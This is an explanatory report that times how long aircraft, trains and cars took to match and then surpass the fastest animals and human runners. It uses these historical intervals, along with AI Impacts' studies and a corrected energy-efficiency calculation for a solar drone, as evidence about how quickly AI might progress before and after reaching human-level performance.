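# How long machines took to surpass the best animals and humans, and what this says about AI

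## What is being timed, and why does anyone time it?

Machines have overtaken animals and people at many tasks, including flying, running, lifting, calculating and playing chess. The first aeroplane was slower than many birds. According to the National Air and Space Museum's *1903 Wright Flyer*, the Wright brothers' machine covered 37 metres in 12 seconds on its first flight, on 17 December 1903. Almost 64 years later, Major William Knight flew a rocket-powered X-15 at 4,520 miles per hour, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *October 3, 1967*. That is more than twenty times the speed of the fastest diving falcon.

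People who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have studied such cases because AI, too, competes with something that evolved, the human brain. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, lists among its main questions when AI systems will have all the capacities of humans and, separately, how fast development will go near that level. Flight and the other older contests offer examples of how machines caught up with a living competitor and what happened afterward.

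### Terms

Timing starts with the *first working machine*, the earliest machine to perform the task, however badly. The *biological record* is the best measured performance of any animal or human on a stated metric, such as metres per second in level flight. *Parity* is the date when the best machine equals that record. *Time to parity* runs from the first working machine to parity, and *time past parity* runs from parity to a later point, which has to be stated each time.

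This report uses two such marks. *Clear superiority* means twice the biological record, and *far beyond* means ten times. Both factors are conventions, but the factor of two helps allow for uncertainty in the record. Published figures for the fastest animal in level flight range from 31 to 47 metres per second, so an aircraft that reaches 50 might not be faster than the fastest animal, while one that reaches 95 clearly is.

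Ratios of this kind make no sense in chess. The Elo system turns chess results into ratings, and only the gap between two ratings is meaningful, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. For games, then, clear superiority means beating the best human in most games, and far beyond means leading the best human by at least 400 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger side should take about 91 per cent of the points. The *human range* in a game is the span between a beginner and the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the range for chess at roughly 800 to 2,882.

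In some fields machines have still not reached the biological record. These fields have *open intervals*, for which we can give only a minimum length.

### Why the years after parity matter most for AI

Time to parity is how long it will take AI to do most work as well as people do. AI researchers call the period after parity *takeoff*. If takeoff lasts thirty years, governments and safety researchers can study systems of roughly human ability, and make mistakes with them, before much stronger ones exist. If it lasts two, they have to do most of their preparation before parity. Forecasters disagree widely about which is more likely, and the historical intervals are one of the few kinds of evidence that do not come from AI itself.

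Time to parity is also a messier quantity, because it depends on how poor the first machine was and how well the best animal or human performed. Neither fact about aeroplanes or steam engines has any bearing on AI. Time to parity is mainly useful for comparing the pace of progress before parity with the pace after.

The main question is whether the biological record makes any difference to engineers. It might, because engineers can use an animal as a model. Copying it stops being useful once the machine is as good as the animal. Buyers might also pay a great deal for a machine that replaces a horse but less for further improvements. Or the record may have no special importance to engineers, in which case progress should look much the same before and after they pass it.

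### Three choices that fix every interval

The date when aircraft surpassed flying animals depends on whether one measures speed, range, endurance or energy use. AI Impacts (2020) compared them on two measures of energy efficiency and named eight others it might have used, including hovering, turning, taking off and landing. The choice of metric can move a date by years even when everyone agrees on the facts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating, because winning one match does not show that the winner is the stronger player overall.

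The starting date depends on what counts as the first flying machine. The National Air and Space Museum calls the Wright brothers' Flyer the first powered, heavier-than-air machine to make a controlled, sustained flight with a pilot on board. If the machine doesn't need an engine, the date moves back to the 1890s and the gliders of the German experimenter Otto Lilienthal. If it can also be lighter than air, the date moves back to the balloons of 1783. People have disagreed about which machine was first even under the museum's conditions. According to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*, the Smithsonian Institution long maintained that the "Great Aerodrome" of Samuel Langley, its own former secretary, was the first man-carrying machine capable of sustained flight. During the dispute, Orville Wright sent the Flyer to a London museum in 1928, and it stayed away for twenty years. Langley also tested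 his machine in 1903, so the dispute changes the starting date by a few months at most.

Fast animals are hard to measure, and the published record has gone down as well as up. A comparison with machines therefore has to specify whether it uses the record as known then or as known today. Audubon's *The Common Swift Is No Longer the Fastest-Flying Animal* describes one such drop, in level flight. (Diving is a separate category, in which the peregrine falcon is fastest, at more than 83 metres per second.) Biologists long gave the title to the white-throated needletail, at 47 metres per second, a figure nobody had properly established. Then a Swedish team used paired high-speed cameras to film common swifts in the fast social flights known as screaming parties. The best reading, reported in *How swift are swifts Apus apus?* (2010), was 31.1 metres per second, which became the new record, a third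 lower than the old one.

The record rose again six years later. McCracken, Safi and colleagues (2016), in *Airplane tracking documents the fastest flight speeds recorded for bats*, followed seven radio-tagged Brazilian free-tailed bats over Texas in a light aircraft, one bat a night, and logged each bat's position every few minutes. The fastest reached 44.5 metres per second over the ground. When the team tested the method on a car, the positions were off by about 90 metres on average, and they calculated that a reading of 45 could mean a true speed anywhere from about 39 to 54. They also excluded one reading of 60 as an outlier.

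An author who worked out in 2005, 2012 and 2017 when aeroplanes first matched birds could therefore have reached three different answers, although no aeroplane had changed. For animals the best current measurement is usually the right one, since swifts and bats were presumably about as fast in 1903 as they are now. Human records are different because people improve. Kasparov's peak rating of 2,851 was the highest in 2006, but Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, perhaps partly because today's players learn from chess programs. The program that passed Kasparov's mark in 2006 was rated 2,902, so it beat both figures, but in other cases the date may depend on which human record is used.

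An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose engineers want to out-dig the mole. In 1900 one of them builds a machine that digs 1 metre an hour, and the speed of the best machine doubles every ten years after that. Naturalists of the time think the mole digs 4 metres an hour, but a careful study in 1990 finds that it digs 8. Some historians would rather count from an 1880 machine that dug a short way and broke. One could also measure the earth moved per unit of energy instead of speed. By that measure, the 1900 machine scores 1/32 as high as the mole, and the best machine's score doubles only every thirty years.

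| Invented case | First working machine | Parity | Twice the record | Ten times the record | Time to parity | Parity to ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, mole at 4 m/h | 1900 | 1920 | 1930 | 1953 | 20 years | 33 years |
| Same, counting the machine of 1880 | 1880 | 1920 | 1930 | 1953 | 40 years | 33 years |
| Speed, mole at 8 m/h | 1900 | 1930 | 1940 | 1963 | 30 years | 33 years |
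| Earth moved per unit of energy | 1900 | not by 2026 | – | – | at least 126 years | unknown |

Time to parity ranges from 20 years to more than 126 for the same moles and the same machines. The last column is 33 wherever it has an entry, which follows from steady doubling. If performance starts at P and doubles every D years, the best machine reaches a record R after D × log₂(R ÷ P) years. It doubles the record D years later, and it reaches ten times the record D × log₂(10), or about 3.3 × D, years after parity. Those last two intervals don't depend on R or P, so with steady doubling only the metric affects time past parity, because only the metric affects D.

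Real machines do not improve this evenly, so the calculation is useful as a baseline. If the best machine took much more or less time to go from parity to ten times the record than 3.3 doublings would take at the earlier pace, the pace of improvement changed after parity, and one can look for the cause.

### The AI Impacts project

The most direct attempt to collect such intervals in order to learn about AI began with AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, published on 24 December 2019. Its premise was that engineers often work on design problems that natural selection has already solved, and that designing an intelligent machine is one of them. The plan was to collect the best evolved and the best engineered solution to each problem, measure both, and track how the engineered ones changed over time.

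The group listed 32 candidate tasks. Many concern movement: flying, hovering, swimming, running, jumping, balancing, travelling far and travelling quickly. Others concern force and structure, such as piercing, striking, compressing, lifting heavy things, moving a joint, and the height of a structure. Three are the work of organs (pumping blood, breathing, and what a liver does). The list also includes detecting, recording and producing both light and sound, and two kinds of chemical analysis, one of them for substances in the air. The rest are properties of materials (tensile strength, elasticity, adhesiveness, heat insulation and toxicity) and ways of handling energy (extracting it from sunlight and storing it). None of the 32 is a mental task, and the group hoped to use them to make predictions about intelligence.

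For each task AI Impacts meant to answer five questions:

1. How long do engineers take to reach half the performance of evolution's best design, then to match it, double it, triple it and so on?
2. What shape does the engineers' performance curve have around the point where they first match evolution?
3. How efficient, per unit of energy or mass, are the first machines that match it, compared with the evolved design?
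4. Once engineers have an equally good solution in absolute terms, how long do they need to find a more efficient one?
5. How closely do the first equally good machines resemble the evolved design?

The first question covers both intervals defined above. Reaching half the record and matching it belong to time to parity, and doubling and tripling it belong to time past parity. The question about the curve concerns whether the record makes any difference to engineers. The two on efficiency allow for a machine that wins by using far more energy, as a lorry does when it outpulls a horse. AI Impacts also said that the more alike the answers were across tasks, the more strongly it would expect AI to fit the same pattern. The rule is sensible, but it needs answers for a good number of tasks.

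The 2019 page still describes a project without results, but results for one task came a year later. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), with Ronny Fernandez as primary author, compared two animals, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, with nine machines, from the Wright Flyer to the Boeing 747-400. Animals came out ahead on both of its metrics. On distance per unit of energy, the butterfly beat the best machine, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. On mass times distance per unit of energy, which takes account of the load a heavy aircraft moves, the albatross beat the 747 by a factor of only 2 to 8. AI Impacts called this weak evidence, since the sample was small and nobody had designed any of the machines purely to do well on these metrics.

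In October 2022, AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a 75-kilogram solar-powered drone, and one of the two results reversed. AI Impacts estimated that the drone was about a hundred times ahead of the albatross on mass times distance. The butterfly still led on distance, now by about 200-fold.

The reversal comes from a calculation that leaves out most of the drone's energy. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in a single full charge of the drone's 24 kilograms of batteries. But solar cells recharged those batteries throughout the flight, so by this method an aircraft that stayed up twice as long would look twice as efficient. AI Impacts also says the flight lasted 26 days, but the US Army account it cites gives 1,500 hours, about 62 days, and mentions 26 days only as the previous record. If the drone emptied its batteries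 once a night for 62 nights, its score falls from 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule to about 1.8, even without counting the power it used by day. That is within the albatross's range of 1.4 to 3.0. The animals' scores have a similar problem, because they leave out the energy that albatrosses and butterflies draw from the wind.

Either way, these results compare finished designs, so they help answer the questions about efficiency but not the one about elapsed time. The project went no further. The AI Impacts site map lists thirteen pages under the comparison, all on the energy efficiency of flight and none on the other 31 tasks.

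In a separate project led by Richard Korzekwa, AI Impacts timed how long AI took to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go, draughts, the video game StarCraft and labelling photographs (AI Impacts, 2020). The chess study found that programs reached the level of a human beginner almost as soon as the first complete program existed, took about 49 more years to become superhuman, and then kept improving for at least 14 years, up to 2020. AI Impacts has published no such count for flying, running or lifting, so those dates have to come from the speed and power records themselves.

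## How long did aircraft take to outfly birds?

Aeroplanes overtook the fastest bird in level flight a little over seven years after the Wright brothers' first flight on 17 December 1903. After almost 123 years, they still have not matched the common swift's time in the air, and the longest aeroplane flight so far is less than a quarter as long. In the table, time to parity starts from the Wrights' first flight, and later intervals start from parity.

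| Metric and animal | Biological record | Parity | Twice the record | Ten times the record | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level speed, common swift | 112 km/h | May 1911 (Nieuport IIN) | February 1920 (9 years after parity) | November 1952 (41 years after parity) | 7 years |
| Level speed, free-tailed bat (less certain) | 160 km/h | February 1912 (Deperdussin Monocoque) | September 1921 (10 years) | March 1956 (44 years) | 8 years |
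| Diving speed, peregrine falcon | about 300 km/h | October 1920 (Nieuport-Delage NiD 29V, in level flight) | September 1931 (11 years) | May 1965 (45 years) | 17 years at most |
| Altitude, Rüppell's vulture | about 11,300 m | July 1927 (Wright Apache) | 1958 (31 years) | no aeroplane yet | 24 years |
| Distance without landing, bar-tailed godwit | about 13,560 km | October 1946 (Lockheed Neptune) | December 1986 (40 years) | no aeroplane yet | 43 years |
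| Time aloft, common swift | about 10 months | no aeroplane yet (best: 67 days) | – | – | at least 122 years |

### Level speed

The speeds in the table are official records, which the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale has certified since 1906. The swift's best measured speed is 31.1 metres per second, or 112.0 kilometres per hour. Alfred Leblanc came within 0.2 kilometres per hour of that in April 1911, and Édouard Nieuport exceeded it a month later, at 119.8 kilometres per hour.

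For most of the seven years before that, aeroplanes hardly got faster. The Flyer's best flight on its first day covered 852 feet (260 metres) at about 34 miles (55 kilometres) per hour, according to *The Decade After*, part of an online history of the aeroplane. This must be its speed through the air, because it was flying into a strong wind and moved over the ground far more slowly. The official record in May 1909 was also 55 kilometres per hour. The Wrights had averaged about 60 in October 1905, but few people knew, because they kept their work secret and patented it, according to Embry-Riddle's *History of Aircraft & Aviation*. Once they began to demonstrate their machines, other builders saw how the Wrights controlled them and soon caught up. The official record rose from 55 kilometres per hour in May 1909 to 204 in September 1913, and it passed the swift's speed after only two years.

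Aeroplanes also had little catching up to do, because the Flyer already flew at about half the swift's speed. It could hardly have flown much slower. In the early nineteenth century the English experimenter George Cayley found that the force of the air on a wing grows with the square of the wing's speed, so a machine heavy enough to carry a person, on wings small enough to hold together, has to move fast to stay up.

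The choice of animal barely affects the date. The bat that McCracken and colleagues tracked at 44.5 metres per second moves parity from May 1911 to February 1912, when Jules Védrines flew at 161 kilometres per hour. The swift is still the safer choice. Many of the swifts in *How swift are swifts Apus apus?* were climbing as they raced, and the faster they climbed, the slower they went forward, which suggests that they were flying as hard as they could. Nobody knew how high the bats were. They also paused their wingbeats more often at higher speeds, a sign of gliding, so the fastest bat may have gained some speed by losing height. Wind is a less likely explanation, because the nearest weather station recorded winds below 6 metres per second in the hours when bats exceeded 40 metres per second. The error range for the bat's speed puts parity between January 1912 and September 1913. Aeroplanes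 were improving so fast that an animal 75 per cent faster than the swift would have kept its lead for less than two and a half years longer.

The date when aeroplanes reached twice the swift's speed, 224 kilometres per hour, is less exact because of the First World War. The official record was 204 when the war began, and the next, set in February 1920, was 275. Unofficially, Norman Spratt reached 216 in Britain in 1914 and Roland Rohlfs reached 262 in the United States in August 1918, so aeroplanes probably passed 224 during the war.

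In November 1952 a US Air Force F-86D Sabre reached 1,124 kilometres per hour, just over ten times the swift's speed of 112. The Bell X-1, an American rocket aircraft, had flown at 1,434 five years earlier, but a bomber had released it in mid-air and its speed never became an official record. Aircraft therefore took 41 years to go from matching the swift to flying ten times as fast, or 36 if the X-1 is counted.

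The clearest change in the pace of improvement came in 1956, long after aircraft outflew birds. If the biological record had mattered to engineers, the pace might have changed near 1911. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which relies on a Wikipedia list that AI Impacts did not verify, finds only one record between 1903 and 1976 that jumped ahead by more than ten years' progress. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet with triangular wings, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. Until then the record had grown by about 16 miles per hour a year, so the gain of 310 equaled 19 years of progress at that rate. From 1956 to 1965 the record grew by 129 miles per hour a year. By 1956 aircraft were already flying at more than ten times the swift's speed, and designers had just overcome the obstacle of the speed of sound.

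### Diving, altitude and distance

A falcon's dive should be compared with an aeroplane's dive, but the official records cover only level flight, so they give the latest possible date by which aeroplanes became faster. In October 1920 Joseph Sadi-Lecointe flew level at 302.5 kilometres per hour, slightly faster than the usual figure for a diving peregrine. That figure is uncertain. McCracken and colleagues say only that diving birds of prey exceed 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour, which aeroplanes passed in 1913. A trained falcon diving beside a skydiver reportedly reached 389 kilometres per hour, which aeroplanes first beat in level flight in 1923.

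The highest recorded bird flight is known from a collision in November 1973, when an airliner over Abidjan, in Ivory Coast, hit a bird at about 37,000 feet (11,300 metres). It was identified from its feathers as a Rüppell's vulture. An American naval pilot, Carleton Champion, had already flown higher in 1927, reaching about 11,700 metres. In 1958 another navy aircraft, a Grumman Tiger, flew twice as high as the vulture.

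No aeroplane has reached ten times the vulture's altitude, which would be 113 kilometres. The X-15 climbed to 108 kilometres in 1963, and SpaceShipOne, a privately built rocket plane, to 112 in 2004. Both coasted to their peak with their engines off, because air that thin cannot hold up a wing. Spacecraft go much higher, but they don't rely on the air to stay up. The interval for altitude is still open because the air becomes too thin, not because engineers worked slowly.

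If balloons count as flying machines, the starting date for altitude moves back to 1783, when the Montgolfier brothers' first balloon rose to about 2,000 metres with nobody on board, according to Embry-Riddle. By 1902 the French meteorologist Léon Teisserenc de Bort had sent enough instrument balloons above 11 kilometres to announce a new layer of the atmosphere, the stratosphere. Machines had therefore matched the vulture at most 119 years after the first balloon flew, before the aeroplane existed. Balloons took longer than aeroplanes, which needed 24 years, partly because early balloonists went up themselves, and a person without oxygen equipment passes out well below the vulture's altitude.

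The longest recorded flight by an animal without landing or feeding is about 13,560 kilometres. A young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flew that far from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days in October 2022, tracked by a satellite tag. Aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic without a stop in 1919, and Charles Lindbergh flew about 5,800 kilometres from New York to Paris in 1927. In 1945 an American B-29 bomber flew some 12,700 kilometres, still less than the godwit. The following year a US Navy Neptune patrol aircraft beat the godwit's distance by flying about 18,100 kilometres from Perth, Australia, to Ohio.

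It then took another 40 years to double the godwit's distance. In December 1986 the Rutan Voyager, an extremely light aircraft whose fuel made up about 72 per cent of its take-off weight, flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world without refuelling. The longest aeroplane flight had grown about 70,000-fold in the first 43 years, but it grew only a little more than twofold in the next 40. On this metric, progress did slow sharply after parity. The cause was the weight of the fuel (the arithmetic is below, under energy efficiency). Matching the godwit played no part, since nobody knew how far godwits flew until satellite tags became small enough to track them.

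### Time aloft

Researchers fitted swifts in Sweden with small motion sensors and found that the birds spent 99 per cent of their ten-month non-breeding season in the air, and that some did not land at all, Thompson reported in *Scientific American*.

AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) describes the longest flight by an aeroplane. AALTO is an Airbus subsidiary that builds the Zephyr, the solar-powered drone whose efficiency AI Impacts estimated. One of these drones took off from Kenya on 20 February 2025 and stayed up for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, about 22 per cent of a swift's ten months. No later flight appears to have come close. Werner's *Heroic Final Flight Of The Skydweller Drone Lasted Eight Days* (2026) describes a much larger solar aircraft that stayed up for eight days before a storm brought it down in the Gulf of Mexico. The American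 company Sceye (2026) reported a flight of just over 12 days by a solar-powered airship.

From December 1958 to February 1959, two pilots, Robert Timm and John Cook, kept a small Cessna in the air over Nevada for almost 65 days by hauling up fuel and food from a truck driving beneath them. According to Osborne's *Zephyr Claims Flight Endurance Record After 67-Day Sortie*, the record that the Zephyr broke had stood for 65 years. Few people had a reason to try to break it, because an aircraft that needs fuel can usually land. Companies now want aircraft that can stay over one area for months to relay phone signals or watch for fires, and that demand pays for drones like the Zephyr.

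Until July 2018, the longest flight without refuelling had lasted 14 days, according to Airbus' *Zephyr S set to break aircraft world endurance record* (2018). The Zephyr raised the record to almost 26 days that summer and to 64 in 2022, but only to 67 in 2025. Airbus has aimed for 200 to 300 days, and a 300-day flight would last about as long as the swift's.

Balloons have already stayed in the air longer than birds. Loon, a sister company of Google that tried to provide internet access from the stratosphere, kept one up for 312 days in a flight that ended in 2020. But a balloon floats without spending energy, so its flight is weak evidence of how long it takes to build a machine that can keep itself up on wings. "Open interval" here refers to aeroplanes.

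### Why the intervals differ

How long aeroplanes took to match birds on each measure mostly depended on how far behind they were in 1903. On its first day, the Flyer reached about half the swift's speed. Its longest flight that day covered 260 metres, about one 50,000th of the godwit's distance, and lasted 59 seconds, less than one 400,000th of the swift's ten months aloft. Aeroplanes have since improved their time aloft almost 100,000-fold and their top speed only about 130-fold, even counting the X-15, yet they are far ahead of the swift on speed and still behind it on time aloft.

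The other reason is that the tasks demand different things. To fly faster, an aeroplane mainly needs a more powerful engine for its weight, and engines improved quickly. At a given height, drag grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power unless designers reduce drag or the aeroplane flies in thinner air. Designers increased power, reduced drag and built aeroplanes that flew higher, and air forces and racing sponsors paid for the work. A very fast flight also needs to last only a few minutes, so the engine can burn fuel at a rate that would empty the tanks within the hour.

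Staying up for ten months requires an aircraft to gather energy as it goes. A swift eats insects, drinks and probably sleeps in flight, and it replaces worn feathers without landing. The Zephyr drone can gather sunlight only by day, so its batteries have to power it through the night, according to AALTO's *Solar-Powered Flight and Payload*. The batteries make up 24 of its 75 kilograms and lose capacity as they are charged and drained. Nobody can replace a worn part in flight. The drone also flies slowly to save power. On its 2022 flight it covered 56,000 kilometres in about 1,500 hours, averaging 37 kilometres per hour over the ground. That is slower than the Flyer's speed through the air in 1903.

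### Energy efficiency

Transport efficiency is the mass moved times the distance, divided by the energy used, in kilogram-metres per joule. AI Impacts estimated it at 0.042 for the Wright Flyer, the first aeroplane, and 0.17 for the Vickers Vimy, the type of bomber that made the non-stop Atlantic crossing of 1919. The estimates for later aircraft were 0.38 for the P-51 Mustang, a fighter of the Second World War, and 0.61 for the Boeing 747-400, an airliner of the late 1980s. The wandering albatross scored 2.2, about 50 times the Wright Flyer's efficiency but less than four times the 747's.

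All the machines and animals in the 2020 study scored within a factor of 100 of each other on this metric. AI Impacts suggested that the band might be "natural for some reason". The physics of level flight supplies a reason. The air has to hold the aircraft up with a force equal to its weight, called lift, and the engine has to overcome the drag. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, for example, the engine has to push with a twentieth of the weight. The score follows:

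efficiency score = (lift-to-drag ratio × share of the fuel's energy that goes into pushing the aircraft forward) ÷ 9.8

The 9.8 is the strength of gravity. A 747 has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17, and its engines use a little over a third of the fuel's energy to push the plane forward. Its score should therefore be about 0.6, which is what AI Impacts found.

The formula also explains why aeroplanes have not flown 135,600 kilometres, ten times as far as the godwit. An aircraft has to carry its remaining fuel, so each extra kilometre takes more fuel at take-off than the one before. To fly that far on ordinary jet fuel, an aircraft with the 747's score would have to weigh about 175 times as much at take-off as at landing, so more than 99 per cent of its take-off weight would be fuel. A solar aircraft does not have this limit, and at the Zephyr's average speed it would cover the distance in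 about 150 days.

The Zephyr overtook the albatross in 2022 with a score of 111.7 because AI Impacts counted the energy in one battery charge but not the sunlight that kept recharging the batteries. Under the formula, that score requires a lift-to-drag ratio of about 1,100 even if the motor and propeller waste nothing. The best sailplanes reach about 70, and *Aerodynamics of gliding flight in common swifts* gives a maximum of 12.5 for a swift in a wind tunnel. Scoring a swift the same way would mean counting only the energy in its last meal before a ten-month flight. The Zephyr's corrected score of about 1.8 counts only the power it used at night. If it uses as much by day, its score is about 0.9.

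*Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) divided the albatross's average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by the energy its body uses in flight, about 50 joules per second. But albatrosses get most of their push from the wind. *Engineers identify key to albatross' marathon flight* (Chu, 2017) reported that one can cover nearly 500 miles in a day with only an occasional flap. An albatross has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20, and muscles turn at most about a quarter of food energy into work, so by the formula it would score about 0.5 in still air. This rough estimate is slightly below the 747's score.

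A fair comparison must treat sun and wind the same way. If all energy counts, the Zephyr, at about 0.9, is probably ahead of the albatross, at about 0.5, and airliners had probably matched the albatross by the 1980s, some 80 years after the Flyer. If only food and fuel count, the Zephyr uses no fuel, so its score has no upper limit. Sailplanes, which ride rising air much as albatrosses ride the wind, were already flying hundreds of kilometres without fuel in the 1930s. Machines are ahead under both rules, though the first result depends on a rough estimate for the albatross. The albatross is ahead only if it may use the wind and machines may use neither wind nor sun, which was in effect the 2020 comparison.

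The monarch butterfly's lead in distance per unit of energy is much larger and has a simpler cause. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the 2020 results, summed them up as "Evolution mostly won" and estimated that a monarch can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. This metric ignores the flyer's weight, so it favours the smallest flyers. A monarch weighs about half a gram, and every machine in the study was thousands of times heavier.

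## How long did land vehicles take to outrun the fastest animals?

Trains were faster than the cheetah, the fastest land animal, by 1848, about 44 years after the first steam locomotive ran on rails. Cars passed it in 1899, 13 or 130 years after the first car, depending on which machine counts as the first. No legged robot is as fast as a cheetah yet. Two-legged robots became faster than the best human runners in 2026, but they are still much slower than a cheetah.

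| Machines and rival | Biological record | Parity | Twice the record | Ten times the record | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains, cheetah | 103.5 km/h | May 1848 (*Great Britain*) | October 1903 (AEG railcar, 55 years after parity) | not with people aboard | 44 years, from 1804 |
| Cars, cheetah | 103.5 km/h | April 1899 (*La Jamais Contente*) | March 1910 (Blitzen Benz, 11 years) | September 1997 (Thrust SSC, 98 years) | 13 years from 1886, or 130 from 1769 |
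| Two-legged robots, human over 100 metres | 9.58 seconds | August 2026 (Tiangong Ultra) | not yet | not yet | 53 years, from 1973 |
| Legged robots, cheetah over 100 metres | 5.95 seconds | not yet | – | – | at least 60 years, from 1966 |

### The animals

The figure of 103.5 kilometres per hour comes from one tame cheetah in Kenya. Craig Sharp timed her in 1965 and published the result in 1997. According to Times Higher Education, he released her 18 metres before the start of a 201-metre course, and she chased meat trailed by a Land Rover. Guinness World Records' *Fastest mammal on land* gives the average of three runs as 103.5, while *The Cheetah's Speed Limit* (Hunter, 2020) gives 102.5. Sharp timed her to the nearest tenth of a second, and an error of that size would explain the difference. Her top speed was probably higher than either figure, because after only 18 metres she must still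 have been speeding up. Writers often cite 110 to 120 kilometres per hour, but Hunter says that nobody knows the true maximum.

Wild cheetahs have produced lower figures. *Locomotion dynamics of hunting in wild cheetahs* (Wilson, Lowe and colleagues, 2013) recorded 367 runs by five cheetahs in Botswana, using collars with satellite positioning and motion sensors. The fastest reached 25.9 metres per second (93 kilometres per hour), averaged over a stride, but the average top speed in a run was 14.9 metres per second. Another collar study, *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey*, recorded nothing above 18.94 metres per second. A hunting cheetah has to turn with its prey, so it seldom has a reason to run at full speed. Sharp's figure is better for comparison with vehicles, since they were also driven as fast as possible in a straight line.

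Racehorses and people are much slower. Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed for a racehorse* gives 70.35 kilometres per hour, set by a filly that ran a quarter of a mile in 20.57 seconds in 2008. The sprinter Usain Bolt set the human record for 100 metres, 9.58 seconds, in Berlin in 2009. The German Athletics Federation's *Biomechanical analyses of selected events at the 12th IAAF World Championships* reports that he took 1.61 seconds to run from the 60-metre mark to the 80-metre mark, an average of 44.7 kilometres per hour. A laser measurement gave 44.2 kilometres per hour, according to Lindstrom (2009).

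### Trains

On 21 February 1804 a steam locomotive built by the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick pulled ten tons of iron and about 70 men along a tramway in south Wales. It covered almost 16 kilometres in a little over four hours, a slow walking pace. The engine was so heavy that it broke the cast-iron rails, and the ironworks went back to horses.

Twenty-five years later, locomotives were faster than any human sprinter. At the Rainhill trials of October 1829, a contest to find an engine for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* reached about 48 kilometres per hour. Trains became faster than racehorses during the next decade. In 1839 a locomotive named *Lucifer* reportedly reached 91 kilometres per hour running downhill in Staffordshire.

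Locomotives outran the cheetah in the 1840s, on the Great Western Railway, which ran unusually large engines on unusually wide track. One reportedly reached 120 kilometres per hour in June 1846, and another, *Great Britain*, reportedly reached 125 in May 1848. Such claims are hard to trust because locomotives had no instrument that recorded their speed, so someone on the train usually timed the gaps between mileposts with a watch. At 125 kilometres per hour, a quarter of a mile takes about 11.6 seconds, and a one-second error changes the result to about 115 or 137. Some famous later claims are doubtful for the same reason. In 1904 a British observer timed the locomotive *City of Truro* at 8.8 seconds over a quarter of a mile and calculated a speed of 102 miles (164 kilometres) per hour, and railway historians have argued about that reading ever since.

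A better reason to accept 1848 is a train's average speed over a long distance. Railway historians credit *Great Britain* with running the 86 kilometres from London to Didcot in 47.5 minutes that May, an average of 108 kilometres per hour. The clocks would have had to be wrong by more than two minutes for the true average to be below the cheetah's speed. The train also started and finished at a standstill, so its top speed must have been well above its average. The date does not depend much on the cheetah figure used. With the wild cheetahs' 93 kilometres per hour, it moves back to 1845, when another Great Western engine reached 98 in a government test. With 120, it stays at 1848 if the report of 125 is right.

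Steam locomotives never doubled the cheetah's speed, which would have taken 207 kilometres per hour. The fastest, *Mallard*, reached 203 in 1938. Electric trains had already passed 207 in October 1903, when two German companies, Siemens and AEG, tested railcars on a military line near Berlin. Siemens reached 206.7, and a few days later AEG reached 210.2. Trains therefore needed 55 years and a switch from steam to electric power to go from parity to clear superiority. The fastest train to carry people, a Japanese magnetic levitation train, reached 603 in April 2015, still less than six times the cheetah's speed. If a rocket sled on rails counts as a train, the US Air Force doctor John Stapp came close to ten times in 1954, when he rode one at 1,017. Sleds with nobody aboard went faster in the same decade.

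### Cars, and the choice between 13 and 130 years

On 29 April 1899 (some accounts say 1 May), the Belgian racing driver Camille Jenatzy drove a torpedo-shaped electric car, *La Jamais Contente*, over a measured kilometre near Paris. He averaged 105.88 km/h and took 34 seconds. A cheetah at Sharp's speed would have taken 34.8 seconds, so only a timing error of about 0.8 seconds or more would change the result. The first recognised car record, set only four months earlier, was 63.15 km/h. Jenatzy and a French count, Gaston de Chasseloup-Laubat, had spent the winter taking the record from each other.

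The starting date is much less certain. Many histories call Karl Benz's petrol-driven three-wheeler, patented in January 1886, the first car. Counting from that patent, cars took 13 years to outrun the cheetah. But in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, a French military engineer, had built a steam wagon for hauling cannon. It moved at about 4 kilometres per hour and had to stop every quarter of an hour or so to build up steam, yet it was a road vehicle that moved under its own power. Counting from Cugnot's wagon, land vehicles took 130 years to outrun the cheetah.

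Neither count compares like with like, because Jenatzy's car ran on batteries. Separating the three power sources gives these intervals, in calendar years:

| Power source | First working road vehicle | First official record above cheetah speed | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1769 (Cugnot) | April 1902 (Léon Serpollet, 120.8 km/h) | 133 years |
| Electricity | 1881 (Gustave Trouvé's tricycle) | April 1899 (Jenatzy, 105.9 km/h) | 18 years |
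| Petrol | 1886 (Benz) | August 1902 (William K. Vanderbilt, 122.4 km/h) | 16 years |

All three kinds of car passed the cheetah within about three and a half years of each other, although the first examples of each kind were spread over more than a century. This is most likely because all three benefited from the same things at the end of the nineteenth century, including better steel, air-filled tyres, and wealthy people who wanted to race. Work on steam carriages had stalled for a long time before that. The French army dropped Cugnot's project. Inventors ran steam coaches on British roads in the 1830s, but high tolls and competition from railways drove them out of business, and from 1865 British law limited steam vehicles to 4 miles per hour and required someone to walk ahead.

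By the definition used here, Cugnot's wagon is the first working machine, so land vehicles took 130 years to outrun the fastest animals. The 13-year figure is a better guide to how fast cars improved once many people were working on them. Anyone predicting how long a new technology will take should first decide whether they mean the time from the first working machine or the time once many people are working on it.

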